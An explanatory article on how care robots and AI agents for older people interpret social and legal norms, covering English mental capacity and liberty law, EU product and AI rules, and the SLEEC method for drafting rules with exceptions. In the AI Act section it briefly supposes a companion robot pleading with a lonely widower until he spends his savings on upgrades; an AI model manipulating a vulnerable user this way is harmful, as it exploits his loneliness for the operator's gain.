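# Human-centric AI for elderly care: how assistive systems interpret social and legal norms

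## What assistive systems do and why norms need interpreting

An assistive system is a robot, a sensor system or a software agent that helps an older adult with daily living, health, safety or company. Engineers have worked on robots for personal care since the 1980s, and the usual argument for them is demographic. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) cites projections that the number of working-age people in Europe for each person aged 65 or over will fall from 4.8 in 1995 to 2.1 in 2050. Simple devices such as wearable alarms, pillboxes, and smoke and flood sensors already do part of the work. Newer systems do more by themselves, so they have to handle questions that a human carer answers many times a day without much thought, such as whether to wake someone, carry out an odd request or tell the daughter. The norms that bear on these questions are general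 and full of exceptions, so a carer or the system has to work out what they require in each case.

### Kinds of assistive system

Engineers call a system autonomous when it selects its own actions towards a goal with little human oversight. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents in roughly the same way. Systems called autonomous can differ greatly in how much freedom they have.

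An automatic medication dispenser has the least autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025) gives the Philips Medication Dispenser and the Black & Decker Pria as examples for the home. Such a device is autonomous only in that it releases the right pills at the right time without anyone having to be there. A home monitor has a harder task. For example, a fall detector that uses a machine-learning model has to determine from sensor readings whether someone has fallen, and it can send an alert before anyone has looked at the data.

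Companion robots mostly choose gestures. Paro, a fur-covered robot seal, moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when someone pets it, and it adjusts to what its owner seems to like. A badly chosen gesture does little harm. Conversational agents, which run on social robots such as ElliQ or as chatbots alone, talk with users or lead memory games for people with mild cognitive impairment. When an agent composes its own replies, nobody approves them before the older person hears them.

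Physical helper robots perform the widest range of tasks. The Care-O-bot, a humanoid robot that the European research project ACCOMPANY adapted for older people's homes between 2011 and 2014, can fetch and carry objects, remind its user of appointments and call for help after a fall. Draper and Sorell (2012), in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use*, a report for that project, add that the robot gives its user's orders more authority than a visitor's. Such robots are autonomous in that they plan their movements and choose when to act, and they do this within arm's reach of a frail person.

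Autonomy also has an older sense that applies to people. Draper and Sorell define a person's autonomy as the ability to set goals in life and choose the means. They distinguish it from independence, the ability to carry out those choices without other people's permission, help or money. A woman who needs a robot to bring her a drink has lost some independence but none of her autonomy. However, giving a machine more autonomy can reduce its user's autonomy.

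### Norms, principles and rules

A norm is a standard of what people ought to do. Legal norms come from statutes, regulations and courts. Social norms are a group's shared expectations about acceptable conduct, such as how to speak to one's elders. The two overlap, and Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) observe in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* that the same idea can carry different sanctions in each. A breach of privacy, for example, may cause embarrassment in one setting and lead to a civil action in another.

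A principle, such as respect for dignity, is the most general kind of norm and names no particular act. A rule is narrower and has the form "when this happens, do that". Townsend and colleagues, whose running example is a robot that helps people dress, connect dignity with using a person's preferred title (Doctor, Professor, Rabbi), letting people make their own tea if they have said they want to, and building help with religious vestments into the care routine. None of these acts follows logically from the word "dignity". Someone who knew a good deal about older people had to use judgement to see the connection.

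The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who with James Childress built medical ethics around four groups of principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), does not consider it a defect that principles leave room for interpretation. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp (1994) argues that principles support rules and verdicts on cases without entailing them, so people must take responsibility for how they apply a principle. On his account, applying principles well depends on character and moral insight. Because a pill dispenser has neither, Townsend and colleagues want people to do the judging beforehand, in consultation with users, carers and lawyers, and to give the machine the resulting rules with their exceptions. This method is known as SLEEC (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms).

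### Open texture

Rules written beforehand cannot settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this limit in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that it applies, and a surrounding penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instance but lack others. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra because the doubtful step is whether the word covers the case at all, so Hart concluded that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

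Hart returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called this feature of rules "open texture" and explained why better drafting cannot remove it. Canons of interpretation help only so far, because they also consist of general words. The deeper problem is that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they have not imagined. Whoever banned cars from the park decided that quiet mattered more than allowing cars, but had not considered whether it also mattered more than letting a child use an electric toy car. Answering that question requires a new choice, which makes the original aim more definite.

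Suppose a nurse tells a care robot after lunch, "Do not disturb the resident." Vacuuming beside the bed would clearly disturb her. A quiet reminder that her three o'clock antibiotic is due might or might not, and the same is true of a camera that silently checks on her or a call she has been hoping to get from her son abroad. The nurse wanted the resident to rest, but did not think of the antibiotic and so never weighed rest against a late dose.

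A prototype helper robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe has a very similar rule. It announces mealtimes, but postpones the announcement when a reading called "userOccupied" is true, meaning the user is busy with personal activities that should not be interrupted. The open-textured word here is "should". No sensor can determine which activities should not be interrupted, so a designer has to decide.

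Lon Fuller (1958), replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that the difficulty reached the core as well. He imagined that some citizens wanted to mount a military truck in working order in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the rule keeps it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller used the example to insist that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That may be too strong as a claim about all law, but similar cases arise every day in care. Shaking a sleeping woman awake clearly disturbs her, yet everyone expects it when the smoke alarm goes off. Draper and Sorell report a case that is harder to judge. An elderly man took out his hearing aids for a nap, did not answer his door or telephone, and woke to find that a fire brigade had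 broken the door down because nobody had a spare key.

Hart thought rules could still be useful despite their open texture. A rule against killing works well, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence, because very little outweighs a life. Where circumstances vary too much for such a rule, the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care" and lets a court decide afterwards what it required. Care instructions range from "never dispense more than the prescribed dose", which resembles the rule against killing, to "respect her privacy", which resembles the standard of reasonable care. Hart warned against formalism, the habit of fixing a word's meaning by a few features and applying it regardless of the consequences. A designer who defines "disturb" as any sound above a certain loudness gets a predictable robot, but settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", without knowing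 their circumstances.

### Obedience, ranking and specification

Having a machine do exactly as its user asks is not a safe way to avoid interpretation. Draper and Sorell discuss a case from the robot ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey, in which an older person orders a lifting robot to release him or her over the side of a high balcony. They argue that the robot should not comply even if the request is competent and freely made, because the robot could not normally verify this. The argument depends on how little information the robot has about the person, so it also applies to many other requests.

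A fixed ranking of the values works no better. Furlan (2024) explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that the usual scheme is lexical ordering, in which the top principle must be completely satisfied before any other counts. If safety ranks first, the smallest reduction in the risk of a fall outweighs any amount of freedom, so a robot following the ranking would try to keep its user in the chair. Draper and Sorell imagine someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker, a choice people readily allow a forty-five-year-old. Ranking autonomy first brings back the problem in the balcony case. Draper and Sorell list six values (autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness) and make autonomy the organising one, but they find it difficult to rank them definitively.

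Many ethicists favour an alternative called specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson developed in 1990. Specifying a norm means adding detail about who, when, where, how and by what means until the norm fits the case, which may resolve the conflict. Beauchamp gives the example of a physician who both treats patients and does research. One specification bars physicians from using their own patients as research subjects. But sometimes everyone is better off if the same doctor does both, so a further specification permits it if the doctor discloses the double role, a duty that did not exist before anyone tried to apply the principle.

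Draper and Sorell's remarks on privacy give a similar example from the home. They define privacy as being able to pursue one's goals unobserved, and infer that a robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders without permission. If a pipe bursts, the robot may shut off the water and then ask the user what to do next, turning to an outsider only if the user is incapacitated. After some falls, it should call for help even against the user's wishes. These rules treat privacy largely as a matter of who is told, and they add an exception that the definition lacked.

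Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that applying a principle can change it, and write that application is "never mechanical, always involves judgement". Furlan doubts that Richardson can consistently hold both that specification modifies a norm's content and that whatever satisfies the specified norm must also satisfy the original. The objection matters in practice because changing a principle is a decision about how somebody will live, and calls for a person with the standing to make it. An engineer might reasonably narrow a principle, since that is a kind of drafting.

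Furlan also argues that no finite principle could cover every morally relevant circumstance. Townsend and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a rule that listed every such circumstance would be too long to use or even to learn. The machine will therefore face some situations that no rule fits, however carefully the rules are drafted.

### What "human-centric" adds to "safe"

The term "human-centric" became common in large part through European policy, particularly the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). That same year, the Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, which Townsend and colleagues list. The first is that people keep their agency and oversee the system. The others cover technical robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the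 good of society and the environment, and accountability.

A human-centric assistive system serves the user's own goals, and people can understand it, correct it and stop it. Sensors that report every trip to the bathroom to a call centre may well make a house safer without doing any of this. For people who can make their own decisions, Draper and Sorell prefer equipment that monitors hazards rather than the householder. A bath sensor would alert the person in the house, who could then press an alarm if they couldn't handle the problem. They would also let users switch off a robot's reminders to use a walking frame. Both proposals accept a little more risk to leave the decision with the resident.

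### Whose interests count

The term "human-centric" does not specify whose interests a system should serve. Draper and Sorell wrote a scenario for discussion groups about Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that heal faster if she moves about. Her Care-O-bot suggests several times a day that she walk to the window. Marie is afraid of falling and ignores the suggestions, and she sometimes takes her leg off its stool so that the cat can sit more comfortably. She tells the nurse that she is moving more. The groups were asked to discuss whether the nurse should have access to the robot's data. Marie has an interest in her comfort and privacy, while the nurse and other care staff have an interest in the ulcers healing.

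Relatives want reassurance, and they may disapprove of how the older person lives. The philosophers Draper and Sorell mention a family who suspect that a younger visitor is after the money. A device that makes private visits easier would add to their worries. Relatives who provide care may also give up a lot, and Draper and Sorell consider whether an older person's freedom to take risks should shrink as the demands on others grow. They are not persuaded that it should, at least for mentally competent people with moderate disabilities, and they put the burden of proof on the carers.

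The care provider, meaning the organisation that runs the home or the visiting service, has budgets to meet as well as residents to look after. Public bodies often favour remote monitoring because it may save on hospital and care-home places. Manufacturers have products to sell, and a review of 20 research projects from 2008 to 2021 by Khaksar and colleagues found a strong emphasis on robots as commercial products and only limited attention to design and ethics. How a manufacturer presents a device can also affect which duties come with it. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes a grey zone in private homes, where many systems count as consumer or lifestyle technology even when they influence care. In residential homes, health, aged-care or medical-device regulation may apply.

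## What the law requires when a machine assists an older person

Two bodies of law apply when a robot helps an older person, and legislators wrote them with little thought of each other. One concerns the person, and sets out who may decide for somebody with dementia and when anyone may restrain them. The other treats the robot as a product and regulates its safety, its software and the data it collects. England is a good case study for the law about the person because most of it is in one statute and the Supreme Court changed an important part of it in June 2026. The product law discussed here is mostly EU law. A manufacturer must comply with it to sell a robot in Dublin, although it does not bind a care home in Leeds that uses the same robot.

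### Deciding for somebody else

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, opens with five principles. Everyone must assume that a person has mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, until someone shows otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking "all practicable steps" to help, or merely because the decision is unwise. Anyone acting for someone who lacks capacity must act in that person's "best interests", and must first consider whether they could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that is "less restrictive" of the person's rights and freedom.

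All the quoted phrases are open to interpretation. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest that practicable steps might include making sure the person is in comfortable surroundings, or having an expert help them express a view. For a resident who is hard of hearing, it could be enough to find her hearing aids and ask again after breakfast. The Act does not define "best interests" because, according to the notes, it covers too wide a range of decisions. Instead, it sets out a procedure. The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, encourage them to take part, and take account of their past and present wishes, beliefs and values. Where practicable, the decision-maker must also consult carers and anyone who holds a power of attorney.

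A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Retaining the information for a short time is enough. An assessor may not conclude that someone lacks capacity merely because of their age or appearance, or because they have a condition that invites unjustified assumptions. Capacity can also differ from one decision to the next and change over the course of a day. A resident may be able to refuse a bath but unable to decide about selling her house. A single field reading "lacks capacity" in a robot's user profile therefore does not reflect the legal test.

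Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives carers some legal protection. If carers take reasonable steps to establish whether a person has capacity, and reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that what they are doing is in the person's best interests, they are liable only as if the person had consented. According to the Act's official notes, this can protect them from claims including battery, false imprisonment and breach of confidence. It does not protect them from claims for negligence.

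Section 5 is hard to apply to a machine because it protects "a person", who must hold the belief "when doing the act". A nurse who takes a resident's arm at the top of the stairs has just looked at her. A manager who programs a robot in May to take her arm in November has formed a belief about residents in general, or about this resident as she was in May. The manager might still have a defence if the settings were recent and specific to the resident, and somebody reviewed them. But the longer the gap between the decision and the act, the harder it is to identify anyone who had a belief about the resident at the time of the act.

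### Will and preferences

The United Kingdom has also ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which takes a different approach. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and obliges states to give them the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's rights, will and preferences. In a 2014 general comment, the UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states should stop making best-interests decisions for adults. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

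For example, a man with advanced dementia may still head for the door at dusk after fifty years of walking by the river every evening. Under the English Act, his carers must consider his wish and weigh it against the risk, and they may conclude that he should stay in. On the committee's reading, they would first work out how he can have his walk.

The committee's reading is contested. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The committee's reading also shares a difficulty with the English Act, because a person's present will can conflict with what they wanted ten years ago, and somebody has to choose between the two. Parliament has not made the convention part of domestic law, so carers in England who follow the Act are acting lawfully. The practical consequence for a designer is much the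 same under either text. The system needs a detailed record of what the person wanted, made when they could still say so.

### Restraint and deprivation of liberty

Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, restraint means using or threatening force against someone who resists, or restricting their freedom of movement whether or not they resist. The official notes to the Act give as examples pulling someone away from the road, fastening their seat belt and sedating them so that treatment can go ahead. A carer may restrain someone only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. A daughter with a power of attorney over her mother's welfare must meet the same conditions, including when she authorises somebody else to restrain her mother, so her request alone does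 not make it lawful to lock the door.

Restraint that lasts long enough or is severe enough becomes a deprivation of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and section 5 of the Act no longer covers it. A care home or hospital then needs an order from the Court of Protection or an authorisation from the local authority under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. This scheme provides independent assessors, a representative for the resident and a right to challenge the arrangements in court. Without an order or authorisation, the home or hospital may deprive someone of liberty only while the court considers the matter, and only for life-sustaining treatment or an act that is vital to prevent serious deterioration.

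For twelve years, staff had a short test for whether care arrangements deprived a person of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that they did if the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Someone without the mental capacity to agree to the arrangements was usually understood to be unable to give valid consent. On 2 June 2026, the court overruled *Cheshire West*. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) gives six reasons, including that the old test ignored the purpose of a restriction, the normality of the setting and the limits imposed by a person's own illness. The court returned to a test of many factors, none of them decisive, with imprisonment in a cell as the comparison for difficult cases.

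The court also separated consent from mental capacity. A resident who cannot weigh up the decision to live in a care home may still know where she is and be able to show whether she is happy there, and the court held that this can count as valid consent. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) turned the ruling into guidance two weeks later. Staff are to consider the type of restriction (such as locked doors), how long it lasts, its effects and how they carry it out. They should also consider whether the person objects, including by trying to leave. The department warns that compliance is not the same as consent, since a resident may be sedated, afraid of the consequences or anxious not to be a burden. It suggests that staff ask themselves, "how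 do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?"

Calinescu and colleagues describe a method in which designers can use a spoken "yes" as a stand-in for the user's autonomy. Since the 2026 ruling, such signs of agreement carry more legal weight on the question of liberty, but they are still weak evidence of mental capacity. A speech recogniser also cannot detect that a resident agreed because she did not want to make a fuss.

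Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported that three charities that had intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The department expects far fewer authorisations in the long term, and a resident without an authorisation does not get the scheme's assessors or representative. People who have stopped protesting are probably the most exposed.

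Judges have begun to place cases along a scale. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes a judgment about TW, a care home resident who repeatedly objected to living there, though mostly to outsiders rather than staff. The judge put a young person happy in a foster placement at one end of the scale and a teenager strongly objecting to a secure unit at the other. People such as AR, who neither clearly objected nor clearly consented, fell in between. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* reports that AR lived with locked external doors, a locked garden gate, window restrictors and round-the-clock one-to-one support, and that the judge in that case applied the Supreme Court's ruling but was scathing about it.

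A restriction that falls short of depriving someone of liberty is still subject to the Mental Capacity Act and may interfere with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention. One judge has been working out what Article 8 requires in such cases over a series of decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses the latest, which concerns twin sisters.

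Parliament legislated in 2019 to replace the safeguards scheme with the Liberty Protection Safeguards. These were due in 2020 but have been postponed repeatedly and have never come into force, according to Mondaq. In October 2025 the government promised a consultation for the first half of 2026. *AGNI*, a comment from the British Institute of Human Rights, notes that the department's guidance after the ruling did not mention it. For now, care homes apply the new definition under the old scheme.

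### The machine as a product

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and bans a few practices outright. Since February 2025, it has been illegal for an AI system to exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability so as to "materially" distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". For example, a companion robot might plead with a lonely widower whenever he tries to cancel his subscription. The harm is hardly significant if he pays €30 for another month, but it very likely is if the pleading continues until he has spent his savings on upgrades. A regulator would have to judge the cases in between.

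The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. A care home is a workplace for its staff but not for its residents, so using a camera to estimate whether a resident is sad may be lawful, while using it to judge a night carer's mood generally is not. Systems that detect pain or tiredness fall outside the ban because the Act classes these as physical states.

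Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that read residents' emotions from biometric data, systems that decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first, and public authorities' systems for assessing who qualifies for care services. AI that is part of a regulated product, or is itself the product, is also high-risk if the product's own safety law requires an outside body to check it, as it does for many medical devices. A reminder app or conversational companion that does none of this is usually not high-risk. Since August 2026, its maker's main duty under the Act has been to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It may not be obvious to a user with moderate dementia.

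Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties apply. The amendment kept the existing bans and added two, described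 in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, but both concern sexual images and have little bearing on care.

A robot with moving parts also falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machinery in which self-learning software performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm before it hits someone. Manufacturers must also address the psychological stress that working alongside the machine may cause. Engineers can measure the force of a collision, but they need some experience with frail people to know what frightens them.

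Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products meant to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, or to compensate for a disability, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. Two identical bed sensors can therefore fall under different laws because one maker advertises "sleep insights" and the other "detection of night-time breathing problems". Australian law makes a similar distinction. Johnston (2022) writes in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly* that a care robot could be a medical device there if it helps with a functional disability, or with communication for users with dementia. She adds that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved Paro, the robot seal, as a therapeutic device.

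Standards supply detail that the statutes lack. ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for three types of personal care robot: those that fetch and carry, those that physically support a person and those that transport one. It covers hazards such as collisions, instability and batteries, and excludes medical devices. The British standard BS 8611, revised in 2023, is a guide to ethical hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on the robot. Both are voluntary. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to follow a standard the EU has officially listed, because their product is then legally presumed to meet the matching safety requirements, but following BS 8611 does not create this presumption.

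### Personal data and companion software

Sensor data about an older person is nearly always personal data, and much of it is health data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects more strictly. A log showing that someone got up five times in the night may reveal a bladder infection. The company that processes the data needs a legal basis and, for health data, a further ground such as explicit consent or the provision of social care. If the user is incapable of consenting, the company may also process data to protect someone's vital interests, but this ground suits emergencies much better than routine monitoring. The company may process only the data necessary for its purpose. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Relatives who use a camera for purely domestic purposes may be exempt from the regulation,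 but the company that stores the footage is not. The United Kingdom has its own version of the regulation.

Johnston doubts that consent can fully meet these rules' requirements, and concludes that informed consent "appears illusory". Her reasons are that the information is complex, relatives may press for a robot because they want relief from the work of caregiving, and the user may decline cognitively after giving consent.

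In the United States, some states now regulate AI companions, meaning software that simulates a continuing human relationship. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. They must also remind users at the start of an interaction, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on suicide and requires operators to disclose that the software is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Both laws could well cover an agent that remembers a widow's stories and asks each morning how she slept, although neither was written with older people in mind. A reminder every three hours will do little for a user who forgets within minutes that the voice is artificial.

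### A resident who wants to go out at night

At two o'clock on a January morning, an 84-year-old woman with dementia walks to the front door of her care home in a nightdress and slippers. The door has an electronic lock, and a robot that patrols the corridor moves into her path. The table sets out how English law would apply and how much of the relevant information the equipment could obtain.

| Legal question | Facts that settle it | What a machine could know |
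|---|---|---|
| Can she make this decision now? | Whether she understands that it is dark and freezing, and can weigh that against her reason for going | The time, the temperature and her words, but not why an answer sounds confused |
| Is anyone restraining her? | Whether the lock or the robot restricts her movement | Nearly everything, since it makes no difference whether she resists |
| Is the restraint necessary and proportionate? | How likely she is to come to harm, and how badly | Weather, past falls and whether the outer gate is open, but not how much risk is acceptable |
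| Would something less restrictive do? | Whether a carer could walk with her, or she could use an enclosed garden | Who is on shift and which doors are locked, but not whether she would accept company |
| Is she deprived of her liberty? | Type, length and effect of all the restrictions on her, and whether she objects | Every attempt to leave, with its time, but not what she meant by it |
| Has somebody already decided? | An authorisation and its conditions, or a decision by an attorney, a deputy or the court | The documents, if staff keep them up to date |

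Whether staff may stop an older woman from going out depends largely on what she says when the robot asks where she is going. If she says she is collecting her children from school, and they are in their sixties, she probably does not understand her situation. If she says she wants a cigarette and will be five minutes, she may well understand it. In that case, staff may offer her a coat and argue with her, but the Mental Capacity Act gives them no power to keep her in, however unwise the outing. A language model could transcribe both answers correctly but lack relevant context, such as her old habit of smoking on the step outside every night.

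The safest legal course is for the robot to call a carer at once and hold the door only until the carer arrives. A one-minute delay is a small restriction, and it gives the carer time to form the belief the Act requires. If no carer is awake at night, however, the lock becomes a substitute for one. The provider would then find it difficult to argue that the lock was the less restrictive option, because the obvious alternative was to employ someone.

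The lock also stops the man in the next room from leaving, though he has Parkinson's disease and his judgement is sound. Nobody may lock him in against his will for his own good, and section 5 would not protect the home if it did so. He needs a code or a key, and everyone needs the door to open in a fire. The day after the Supreme Court's ruling, Warwickshire County Council (2026) told care homes to avoid blanket approaches and to keep applying for authorisations where they were uncertain.

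Stopping a resident at the door on one night is a question of restraint. If it happens on fourteen nights in a month, the home has to consider whether it is depriving her of her liberty. Machines are useful because they record each attempt to leave, which is evidence that she objects. The department tells homes to refer a resident to the local authority if they are in doubt about her objections, or if she seems content at some times and not at others. But if a robot learns that an offer of tea turns her round every time, the day staff will see a contented resident, and nobody will find out that she tries to leave every night unless the system reports it.

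TW's case shows why records, such as a log of door openings, are no substitute for talking to the person. An experienced assessor who had been unable to engage with TW concluded that the placement did not deprive her of her liberty. The local authority's social worker accepted that, without that engagement, the assessor had probably missed relevant information, and the authority took a neutral position in court.

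Courts, too, sometimes start with questions other than whether a person is deprived of liberty. A hearing in July 2026 concerned a man in his seventies with dementia, who had once been admitted to hospital after he was found disoriented and wandering the streets. The judge gave priority to whether his care was in his best interests and no more restrictive than necessary. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Objections (and breached conditions) after AGNI* (2026) describes this as typical of the judges its author has watched since the ruling. Those two questions arise even when a robot's restrictions are too slight to amount to a deprivation of liberty.

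If the same woman lived in her own house and her son fitted the lock, the care home scheme would not apply, and only the Court of Protection could authorise a deprivation of liberty. The department adds that restrictions at home need to be greater to count as one. The Act's rules on restraint still apply to the son, though he may not know about them.

### Who answers when the system gets it wrong

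A robot cannot be sued or prosecuted, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations around it. If the lock confines a resident unlawfully, she can sue the care provider for false imprisonment without proving any injury. Where a public authority arranged or paid for her care, she may also have a human rights claim. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care services in England, can act against a provider that uses disproportionate restraint or deprives someone of liberty without authority.

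If the robot lets her out and she is found in the snow, the claim is likely to be for negligence. To decide whether the provider took reasonable care, a court would look at how many staff were on duty, whether anyone had tested the alarm, and what happened to the alert. A carer who switched the alarm off because it had rung eleven times that night may have been careless, but the employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness, and may itself be at fault for installing an alarm that rings so often.

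The manufacturer is liable for a defective product. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability without proof of fault, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which governs products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect", and the court must consider the needs of its intended users. A door sensor that works only for someone walking at a normal pace could fail this test in a care home. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product is defective if the claimant shows that this is likely.

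Liability is hardest to settle when a resident is harmed even though every part of the system worked as intended. The manufacturer supplied a template rule, the provider set the threshold, a nurse approved the settings, and the robot followed them in circumstances nobody had foreseen. There may be no defect and no one person who was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease fault-based claims over AI but abandoned it in 2025, so national courts will have to decide such cases under ordinary negligence law. They will want to know who chose the rule and what that person knew about the resident. In the United Kingdom, a provider cannot use a waiver signed by the family to exclude its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence.

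## Turning principles into rules with exceptions

A court that wants to know who chose a care robot's rule, and what that person knew, needs a record of how the rule was made. The SLEEC method of Townsend and colleagues would produce one, because the users, carers and experts who write the rules also note which principle each exception supports and which it undermines. Townsend and colleagues work through the method for their dressing robot as a proof of concept rather than a field trial.

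### From principles to a first rule

The group first collects principles. Townsend and colleagues start with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross: keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, not harming others, doing good, improving oneself, and justice. Like Ross, they do not rank these duties. The group adds principles from statutes, professional codes, religious teaching and the people who will live with the robot, then selects those relevant to the robot's task. For dressing, these are autonomy, privacy, doing good and avoiding harm.

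A robot cannot detect any of these principles directly, so in the second stage the group looks for proxies, concrete things that can stand in for them. The proxies for autonomy are whether the user has agreed to something and whether the robot follows the user's instructions. For avoiding harm, they are physical and psychological well-being. For privacy, they are keeping an undressed person out of view and handling personal data properly. A proxy is always narrower than its principle, and Townsend and colleagues accept that rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

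Engineers then list the robot's capabilities, and the group asks how each one might serve or threaten a proxy. Voice recognition serves autonomy because it lets the user give orders. A camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one. The robot can make voice-only calls to its support team because the user may be undressed.

This step limits the rules to what the robot can do, since a rule about facial expressions is pointless for a robot that cannot read faces. It can also show that the robot needs another capability. Calinescu and colleagues point out that if a care robot can tell that someone is unwell, the duty of care means it also needs a way to call for help.

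The group writes preliminary rules from these links, without exceptions for now. If the robot cannot find a garment, it tells the user. If the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot calls support by video. The simplest rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, and Townsend and colleagues develop this rule furthest.

### The curtain rule

As it stands, the rule favours autonomy, because the robot obeys the user's order. In the third stage, the group looks for concerns, which are ways that following the rule could undermine another principle. This robot works with people who are half dressed, so opening the curtains at the wrong moment would violate their privacy.

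The fourth stage is to decide whether the concern amounts to a conflict. Townsend and colleagues use the philosopher John Horty's definition, in which an agent faces a conflict when it ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Here the robot ought to obey and ought to keep the user out of view. The group resolves the conflict by judging which principle is more important in this context. Townsend and colleagues call this importance "salience", and they do not claim that the same principle would take priority in other contexts.

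During dressing, the group gives privacy priority and adds an exception. The robot opens the curtains *unless* the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. This protects privacy and supports explainability, the principle that people should be able to find out why a machine acted as it did. However, it reduces autonomy because the robot now refuses an order, and it counts against psychological health because a refusal can upset people.

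In the fifth stage, the group labels the rule (this one is both ethical and social), rates how severe its effects are, and sends the longer version back to the third stage. On this second pass, the main concern is that a user who badly wants the curtains open may become very agitated when the robot refuses. The group rates that harm as severe and adds a second exception: *unless* the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains. This exception puts autonomy and psychological health ahead of privacy.

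The rule increases the user's autonomy in an odd way, because the robot gives way to her distress rather than to her right to decide what happens in her own bedroom. If she calmly repeats her request five times, the robot refuses each time, which gives her a reason to start shouting. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) mentions a patient with claustrophobia who insists on having the curtains open while the robot dresses her. Under the finished rule, she would have to panic before the robot agreed. An exception for a user who knows that people can see in, and wants the curtains open anyway, would treat privacy as hers to give up. The method allows for such an exception, but somebody in the group has to think of it.

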